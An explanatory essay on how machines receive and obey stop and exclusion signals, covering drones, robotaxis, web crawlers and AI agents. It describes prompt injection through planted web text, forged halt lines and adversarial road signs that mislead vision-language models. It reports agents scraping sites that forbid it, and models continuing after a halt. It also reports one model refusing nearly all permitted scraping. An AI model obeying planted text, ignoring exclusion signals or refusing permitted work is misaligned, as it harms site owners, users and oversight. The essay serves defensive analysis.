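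It can be hard to establish why a drone went off course, as stray Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states and Finland show. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) gives that count as of December 2026 and reports that six drones had fallen in Estonia. One hit a power plant's chimney in March. OSW's *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026) considers Russian electronic warfare the likely cause of that crash. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) reports that Ukraine gave the same explanation when it apologised to Finland for two others. Estonia's defence minister, however, also lists human or technical errors in setting the routes as possible causes. Even if Russia did interfere, jamming alone could have sent a drone off course without feeding it a false position.

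Europe's Galileo satellites have offered authenticated navigation data since 2025, so a receiver can check that the data came from the satellites. This makes forgery harder but doesn't fully prevent replay attacks, in which an attacker records the genuine signal and retransmits it after a tiny delay to shift the receiver's calculated position.

### Words on signs

Some experimental cars and drones use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and can describe a scene or choose an action. These models need to read signs such as "Bridge out" to operate safely. But the model converts the words in the picture and the instructions from its developer into the same kind of internal data. It has learned from examples which words usually matter, but it has no field recording who wrote them. An instruction on a poster can therefore influence the model almost as if it came from the operator.

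In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs designed to mislead driving and drone systems. The signs succeeded in up to 81.8% of trials with a driving model, up to 68.1% with a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing, and up to 95.5% with a drone looking for a particular vehicle. They also tested signs on a small real robotic car, with success rates above 87%.

These high rates come from research systems, tested mostly in simulations or on recorded images. The researchers also searched for wording that worked well, so a random poster would succeed much less often. Commercial robotaxis combine cameras with laser scanners, radar and detailed maps, and developers have released stronger models since these tests.

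A sensible defence is to limit how vehicles can respond to text on a sign. The text might make a car slow down or ask a remote worker, but it should never make a car cross an occupied crosswalk or a drone land on a crowded roof. This protects people from a false "go" but leaves the car open to a false "stop", the weakness people exploited with the cones. A car can reduce that weakness by checking the sign against its map, the closure feed and the behaviour of other traffic.

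### Text planted in a web page

Suppose an agent is reading a newspaper article online, and a reader has posted a comment telling AI agents to halt. The newspaper might have put a genuine instruction to halt in the same place. In both cases the agent receives a single stretch of text, and even an encrypted connection doesn't show whether the editor or a reader wrote the instruction. Security researchers call planted instructions of this kind prompt injection.

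A model that reliably obeys genuine stop signals is also easy to stop with forged ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped mid-task in Munirathinam's experiments, it was obeying an unsigned line in a command's output. Anyone able to write to that output could have added the same line.

Developers have tested several defences, mostly against planted text that tells an agent to do something harmful. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Anthropic, 2025) reports 123 test cases on a browser agent. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of them without special safeguards and in 11.2% with them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1% for a newer model with better safeguards, and said that this was still a meaningful risk. A planted stop signal may succeed more often than these attacks did, because stopping looks harmless and a cautious model is likely to comply.

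Low attack success rates can also reflect weak tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of these defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

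A stronger approach changes the program around the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone. A separate model reads the untrusted pages but can't call any tools, so text in a page can't add steps to the plan. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for one without the protection.

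An agent that treats all text on a page as data would ignore genuine halt signals there as well as forged ones. A website owner who wants to stop an agent therefore needs a separate channel that commenters can't write to, such as a signed header that the harness checks. The operator's halt flag should likewise stay outside anything the model reads.

### When to obey an unproven signal

Some signals will arrive without proof for years to come, such as a telephone call from a volunteer fire department. The rule for closures in the gas-leak example applies to them too. If p is the probability that the signal is genuine, H the harm from ignoring a genuine one and C the cost of obeying a false one, obeying is better when:

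p > C / (C + H)

As an invented example, assume that driving into the gas is 200 times as bad as a needless detour. A car should then avoid Mill Street if the chance that the warning is true is above 1 / 201, or about 0.5%, even if the caller is probably a prankster.

An emergency stop on a motorway is different because a stationary car in a fast lane may cause a crash. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the driverless-car crashes reported to California's DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to research cited by the California State Assembly. Federal regulators investigated Cruise after its cars braked hard and other drivers hit them from behind. Suppose obeying a false stop signal does 500 units of harm, and ignoring a genuine warning that a bridge ahead has collapsed does 1,000. The threshold for obeying the signal is then 500 / 1,500, or about a 33% chance that it is genuine.

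Slowing down and taking the next exit is a useful third choice. Suppose the loss is only 5 when the signal is false, but a fifth of the danger remains when the signal is genuine.

| Action | Cost if the signal is false | Cost if it is genuine | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0 | 1,000 | Below 0.6% |
| Slow down and leave | 5 | 200 | Between 0.6% and 71% |
| Stop in the lane | 500 | 0 | Above 71% |

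Slowing down is the best response over most of the range of probabilities that a signal is genuine. A company that gave its cars no option between continuing and stopping would have to make them stop in the lane for a signal that was only 34% likely to be genuine.

### How obedience attracts forgeries

The rule treats p as a fixed property of the message, but p depends on how many people bother to send false ones. If a company receives g genuine unproven signals a month and f false ones, p is g / (g + f). Obeying is then better, by the same rule, as long as:

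f / g < H / C

With the detour numbers, H / C is 200. A company that receives ten genuine calls a month should therefore keep obeying all calls until pranksters make 2,000 fake calls a month. At that point, the needless detours cancel out the benefit of obeying the genuine calls. Beyond it, the company should ignore every call under the rule, including the ten genuine ones. Each decision is correct for the individual call, but together these decisions let attackers eliminate the channel's whole value.

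In August 2023, someone in Poland used railway radio frequencies to send a signal that triggers an emergency stop. Reuters' *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network* (2023) reported that the country's security agency was investigating. Trains obeyed the stop command without authentication, according to Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways*. More than 20 trains stopped near Szczecin late in the evening, and traffic resumed around two in the morning. CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland* describes how unauthorised signals stopped trains on another line within two days.

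The first success showed that the command worked, and either the same people or imitators may have repeated it. ASIS International's *Polish Pranksters or Russian Saboteurs* reports that police arrested two Polish men in their twenties, and that investigators had not determined whether the motive was a prank or sabotage.

A company should therefore consider how many false signals its policy will attract, as well as how likely a given message is to be genuine. Refusing unverified orders on motorways may occasionally cause harm, but it means attackers gain nothing by forging them. Obeying unverified orders to make small detours is still sensible until false ones become frequent, since pranksters get little satisfaction from briefly diverting a robotaxi.

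### Reducing the harm of a false order

Limits on area and duration are the best protection in all four cases, because they reduce C regardless of who sent the order or why. If an unverified call can close a street for only ten minutes, the company must also limit repeat calls, or a prankster could keep the street closed all day. It could require a signed order to extend the closure beyond the first ten minutes. Signed orders should have looser limits, but the company should still be suspicious of a state-wide order, even if the signature is valid.

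A second channel protects against forgery if the attacker doesn't control it. The fire department's known telephone number is such a channel for a closure, as radar was for the Embraer. A second channel protects against a mistake only if it reaches someone who has judged the situation separately. In Hawaii, asking a second officer would have helped, because only one employee believed the missile was real.

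McGinnis recommends that at least two qualified people check any alert that would affect a large share of the population. This rule works well for closing a whole city to robotaxis but poorly for closing Mill Street, where a small department may have only one dispatcher on duty at night. Requiring human confirmation at the receiving end is riskier. Some Hawaiian broadcasters did not relay the missile alert because their equipment was not set to forward it automatically. This happened to limit the false alarm, but in a real attack it would have left people without a warning. McGinnis reports that automatic forwarding would become the norm.

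Penalties deter people who can be identified and have something to lose. The broadcaster iHeart paid $1 million for the replayed test and had to delete recordings of alert tones from its production libraries. The FCC also fined Viacom and ESPN a total of $1.4 million for using the tones in film advertisements. Such fines have less effect on an anonymous hacker or a foreign military. Penalties for officials should apply only to orders they know are false, because a fire chief who fears punishment for an honest mistake may wait too long to close a street.

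Cancellation has to be quick, but a forged cancellation can send cars into a real leak. A department should prepare a signed correction in advance, leaving only the order's number to fill in, and send it through every channel that carried the original. After Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, the FCC noted that its rules on state alert plans did not specifically require procedures for preventing and correcting false alerts. A dispatcher who can close a street in 30 seconds should be able to correct a mistake just as quickly, and drills should include both.

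## Checking whether machines complied

Showing that a machine obeyed an exclusion signal requires evidence that the signal was available, that the machine received it, and that the machine then acted accordingly. Outsiders can often check only how the machine acted. If a robotaxi is on Mill Street ten minutes after the fire department closes the street, a bystander can film the car, but the video doesn't show whether the order reached the company or whether the company passed it on to that car. Only the sender and the receiver have records of those steps.

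Website owners have a similar problem, because a server log lists the pages a crawler fetched but not what robots.txt contained that day. If the log contains no request for robots.txt, the crawler may have ignored the file, or its operator may have used a copy that another of its programs fetched.

| Machine and signal | Evidence that the signal was available | Evidence that the machine received it | Evidence of conduct |
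|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler, robots.txt | Dated copies of the file | A request for the file in the server log | Requests for closed pages |
| Robotaxi, emergency order | The fire department's sent message | The company's records | Cameras, witnesses, the company's records |
| Drone, new restricted zone | The published zone and its times | The records of the app or operator | Radio broadcasts, radar |
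| AI agent, halt | The server's or harness's log | The harness's log, though the model may still have overlooked the text | Commands the agent ran afterwards |

The best evidence of compliance comes from comparing what machines do with and without the signal. A machine that acts as the signal requires may be doing so for another reason. For example, a robotaxi may have stayed off an excluded street only because no passenger wanted to go there.

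### Changing the file and watching the crawlers

Kim and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for robots.txt. They logged visitors to 36 university websites over 40 days and tested instructions ranging from a request for slower crawling to a ban on crawling the whole site. The study included 130 bots that identified themselves and many anonymous visitors.

Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules. Some types of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt.

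Operators may follow rules only when doing so is easy, but some of the difference in compliance could be coincidence. A bot that fetches two pages a day will usually obey a 30-second delay without having read the rule, but it can obey a total ban only by not visiting. An experimenter can reduce this problem by comparing each bot with its own behaviour before the change. It also makes sense to exclude the first day after a change, since crawlers may keep an old copy of the file for 24 hours.

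The study's main weakness is that bots supply their own names, so a false name can damage another company's compliance record or hide a bot among human visitors. Signed requests would help only with operators that choose to sign. The sites also belonged to one kind of institution, and bots may behave differently on the site of a newspaper or an online shop.

### TollBit's 15%

TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026) is based on ordinary traffic from the first half of 2026 instead of an experiment. TollBit sells publishers licensing and paywall services for AI bots, so it benefits if publishers decide that robots.txt is not enough. According to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*, the data covers bots from 40 scraping vendors on the sites of 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European.

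Darth Sahara (2026), in *ChatGPT-User обошёл robots.txt на 54% проверенных страниц*, explains that a bypass is a successful request for a page that the publisher has explicitly closed to that bot. TollBit counts bypasses even by companies that say robots.txt may not apply to their user-triggered fetchers, so a bypass does not always mean that a company broke a promise.

The headline figure is about 15%, but published accounts differ on what it measures. Search Engine Journal describes it as the share of identified AI page fetchers that reached disallowed pages on European sites. Darth Sahara describes it as the share of AI bots' requests that went to disallowed pages on European and North American sites combined.

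The percentage of fetchers that bypass robots.txt could be very different from the percentage of requests that are for closed pages. Suppose 20 fetchers make 10,000 requests between them, and only three of the fetchers request closed pages, 100 each. Then 15% of the fetchers have bypassed robots.txt, but only 3% of the requests were for closed pages.

The 15% figure is more likely to be a share of requests, because earlier reports in the series counted requests. TollBit found bypasses in 13.26% of requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in late 2024. Digiday put the share at 30% of all AI bot scrapes in the fourth quarter of 2025. A fall from 30% to 15% would be encouraging if both figures covered the same sites and bots, but the sample may have changed.

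Even if 15% is a share of requests, the other 85% doesn't measure compliance, because many of those requests were probably for pages that were open to bots. When a bot obeys a ban, it makes no request for the page, so the server has nothing to log. Calculating a compliance rate would require knowing how often bots skipped a page because of a ban, and only their operators could record that.

A bot can also have few recorded violations because few sites have tried to exclude it. PPC Land notes that only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. A low count of bypasses in Europe would therefore be weak evidence that Claude-User keeps Anthropic's promise to respect the file. ChatGPT-User faces more bans than any other fetcher, so it has more chances to be caught ignoring one.

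The regional comparison is uncertain too. TollBit found four times as many AI scrapes on the median European site as on the median North American one, and found that bots ignored European sites' instructions nearly three times as often. Digiday reports that data from Cloudflare and the security company DataDome does not show the same gap in scraping. Part of the difference may come from which publishers use TollBit. DataDome's Jérôme Segura also attributes some of the variation between publishers to how many of the bots visiting them identify themselves, since those bots are easier to track.

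The number of sites found to ban a crawler depends on how refused requests for robots.txt are counted. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) first reported that 25.2% of 7,083 popular websites blocked OpenAI's GPTBot, including 715 sites whose servers had refused requests for the file. Under the standard, a crawler may treat such a refusal as if the site had no robots.txt, so AnswerIndex removed those sites, and the figure fell to 16.8% of 6,368. A GPTBot visit to one of the 715 sites would have counted as a violation under the first method but as permitted under the second.

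### Telling agents to scrape

In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt directly instructed AI agents to scrape websites and observed whether they refused. The main sample was 1,626 popular sites that explicitly prohibit scraping in their terms of service or robots.txt. Most agents complied with the ban less than 5% of the time.

The test can show whether an agent looked at the rules, which a website's log usually can't. Agents that checked the terms and robots.txt still had low compliance rates, so failure to find the signal cannot fully explain noncompliance. The same is true of the OpenAI models in Munirathinam's experiments that mentioned a halt and kept working.

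The researchers also used 269 sites that do not prohibit scraping. Agents often refused to scrape these as well, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 98.8% of the time. The second sample is needed because an agent that refused every request would score 100% on the forbidden sites without reading their policies. The difference between an agent's refusal rates on the two kinds of site is a better measure of whether it follows signals. If an agent refuses 99% of requests on both kinds, the signal has not changed its behavior.

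In a comparison, 180 people complied about as often as the agents but were much more likely to refuse when scraping was allowed. Part of the difficulty may therefore come from the policies, many of which are long documents written for lawyers.

The direct instruction limits what the test can show about everyday use, because an agent that has to choose between obeying its user and obeying a website may behave differently from one that can pick another source. Imperial and colleagues present the results as a measure of legal compliance, but courts differ on how much legal force such a ban has, and ignoring it isn't always unlawful.

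### Why the figures can't be averaged

| Source | What it counts | What a high figure means | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Bots' behaviour under different robots.txt rules | More compliance | Bots that hide or fake their names |
| TollBit | Visits to disallowed pages | More bypassing | Occasions when a bot stayed away |
| Imperial and colleagues | Refusals of an instruction to scrape a forbidden site | More compliance | Agents acting without that instruction |

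TollBit's 15% is a rate of noncompliance and the 5% in *ScrapeBench* is a rate of compliance, but converting one of them would not make them comparable. TollBit counts web traffic, which a busy fetcher can dominate, whereas *ScrapeBench* gives each agent the same list of sites. *ScrapeBench* also includes bans written in ordinary prose, which a crawler that reads only robots.txt would miss.

The best source of evidence on compliance depends on the decision it will inform. A newspaper choosing whether to rely on robots.txt should start with its own server log, since the bots that visit its site may differ from those that visit others. Microsoft's analytics service Clarity has flagged apparent violations for site owners since June 2026, according to PPC Land. A company choosing an agent for its staff would learn more from a test like *ScrapeBench*. A regulator testing whether a new rule works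 should change the signal on a random selection of sites and compare them with the rest.

Server logs also can't show what a company does with a page after fetching it, so they are little help in checking whether the company obeyed a ban on AI training. Researchers can ask a model to recite text from a closed site. If it succeeds, it has probably been trained on that text, but the text may have come from a copy on another site or from a visit before the owner added the ban. PPC Land notes that AI answers may still cite a site that blocks crawlers. To check compliance with a training ban properly, an inspector would need the company's records of where each document came from, when the crawler fetched it and which preference applied at the time.

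### Notices and reports about driverless cars

California police can record an apparent traffic violation by a driverless car in a notice of noncompliance addressed to the manufacturer. Official sources differ on when police gained this power. The California State Assembly gives the date as January 1, 2026, almost four months before the state finalised its updated regulations.

The officer puts the notice in the car with the registration and insurance documents. The notice lists the alleged violation, licence plate, time and place, and confirms that the car was driving itself. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours from receipt if the officer requested priority review because the driving appeared to endanger people.

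The evidence therefore reaches the DMV through the company it concerns. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and the California State Assembly says it is unclear how they could make sure a notice arrived. If a company lost one, the DMV might never know it had existed. Having the officer send the DMV an electronic copy would solve this at little cost.

The notice carries no set penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV would do after receiving one. A human driver who gets a ticket faces a fine and, after enough violations, a suspended licence. The DMV can cut a company's fleet, area or operating hours, or require a human test driver, and repeated notices could help it justify such a restriction.

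The DMV can also ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking, steering and distance from other objects. This would help to reconstruct a near miss, but it would be less useful for checking the gas-leak order, because the data listed does not include the messages the company or the car received. An officer who finds a robotaxi inside the circle at 14:10 cannot prove that the company missed its two-minute deadline.

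Companies must separately report when a driverless car becomes immobilised. The definition covers a car that stops in a travel lane, can't continue, and has to be retrieved or driven by a person at the scene or a remote driver. The report includes:

- the road's speed limit and how many minutes the car was stopped
- what the company tried before a person took over
- whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene
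- whether it stopped on rail tracks
- whether several of the company's cars were immobilised at the same time

The definition excludes a car that blocks a lane and then drives off by itself. By Waymo's count, its cars drove off by themselves after more than 96% of the 1,593 stops in the San Francisco blackout, so fewer than 64 stops would have met the definition. The reports help find cars that need rescuing, but they could leave out most of the stops in a disruption like that one.

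Other required reports cover crashes, system failures, miles driven and, for vehicles on testing permits, hard braking. The California State Assembly lists no report on whether a fleet obeyed an emergency geofence. A useful report would give the time the company received the order, the time it directed its fleet, the number of cars inside the area at that point, and the time the last one left. Companies would need to report successful clearances as well as failures, or nobody could calculate how often the system works.

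### What a drone's broadcast can prove

Most drones that need registration in the United States must broadcast remote identification, a radio message that nearby phones and other receivers can pick up. It contains an identification number, the drone's position, height and speed, and the time. It also gives the position of the pilot's controller or, for drones with an add-on transmitter, the take-off point. The drone sends the message about once a second.

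Suppose a fire engine at the gas leak carries a receiver. The delivery drone needs about 15 seconds to fly out of the closed area, so the receiver could record about 15 positions. If the drone hovered over the leak for two minutes instead, the receiver could record about 120 positions inside the closed area. These records would be strong evidence of where the drone claimed to be.

A record identifying a drone inside the closed area would not show whether the pilot had learned about the closure or had permission to stay. The fire department's own drone would produce the same kind of record. The authorities can use the identification number to find the registered owner, but somebody else may have been flying.

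The record could also be false. The US rule does not require drones to digitally sign the broadcast, so someone with a suitable transmitter could imitate another drone. A genuine drone will also broadcast the wrong position if its satellite navigation has been spoofed. Radar, a camera or a second receiver in a different place could help confirm a sighting.

Receiving no signal proves even less, because it could mean that the sky is empty, a building is blocking the signal, or the pilot has disabled the transmitter. A small recreational drone may not have to broadcast. A department that wants evidence that a zone is empty therefore needs a way to detect drones without relying on their broadcasts.

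### Signed receipts and tamper-evident logs

If the fire department keeps the robotaxi company's signed acknowledgement of order 412, it has evidence that the company received the order, which is usually missing. The acknowledgement should include the time and a hash of the order, a short code that software calculates from the text. Changing even one character of the order changes the hash, so the company can't later claim that the order it received gave a radius of 100 metres instead of 300.

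To show what happened next, the company can keep a tamper-evident log, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. A minimal log for the gas leak might look like this, with shortened, invented codes:

```
no.  time      event                            signed by   previous
1    14:00:00  order 412 sent                   fire dept   none
2    14:00:05  order 412 received               company     a41c
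3    14:00:40  direction sent to cars 1-6       company     07be
4    14:00:45  direction received by cars 1-5   cars 1-5    e932
5    14:02:50  cars 1-4 outside the area        cars 1-4    5d08
6    14:04:10  car 5 outside the area           car 5       c17f
```

Entries 2 and 3 show that the company took 35 seconds to direct its fleet, within California's two-minute limit. If an employee later changed the time in entry 3 from 14:00:40 to 14:00:10, that entry's hash would no longer match e932, the code stored in entry 4.

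The employee could hide the change by recalculating every later code and obtaining new signatures from the cars, whose software the company controls. To prevent this, the company should send the latest code to the fire department or the regulator every minute or so. A rewritten log then wouldn't match a code that the company can't change. The recipient doesn't need to see the log itself until there is a dispute, which matters because a record of cars' movements can reveal where passengers went.

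A tamper-evident log preserves false entries along with true ones. If car 5 calculates its position wrongly, it may sign a statement that it has left while it is still beside the leak. The department can use spot checks to detect such errors. For example, a firefighter could write down a robotaxi's plate and location at 14:05, and an inspector could later compare the note with the log.

Inspectors also can't use the hashes to detect an event the company never recorded. If the company left car 7 out of the log from the start, every hash would still match. An inspector would have to compare the log with an independent list of the company's cars, or with sightings on the street.

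Car 6 is in the log but never replied. It could be switched off in a depot or driving along Mill Street with a broken modem. The last position the company recorded for it may narrow the possibilities, but the log can't show whether it stayed out of the area. The correct entry is "unknown", and counting it as compliant because nobody saw it inside the area would be misleading.

Other machines may never have connected to the system at all. Suppose the circle also contains two robotaxis from a company the department has no contact details for. The clearance rate in the log is five cars out of six, or 83%, but the department has confirmation for only five of all eight cars, or about 63%. Cameras on the streets leading into the circle could count the cars missing from the log, because they don't depend on a car having received the order.
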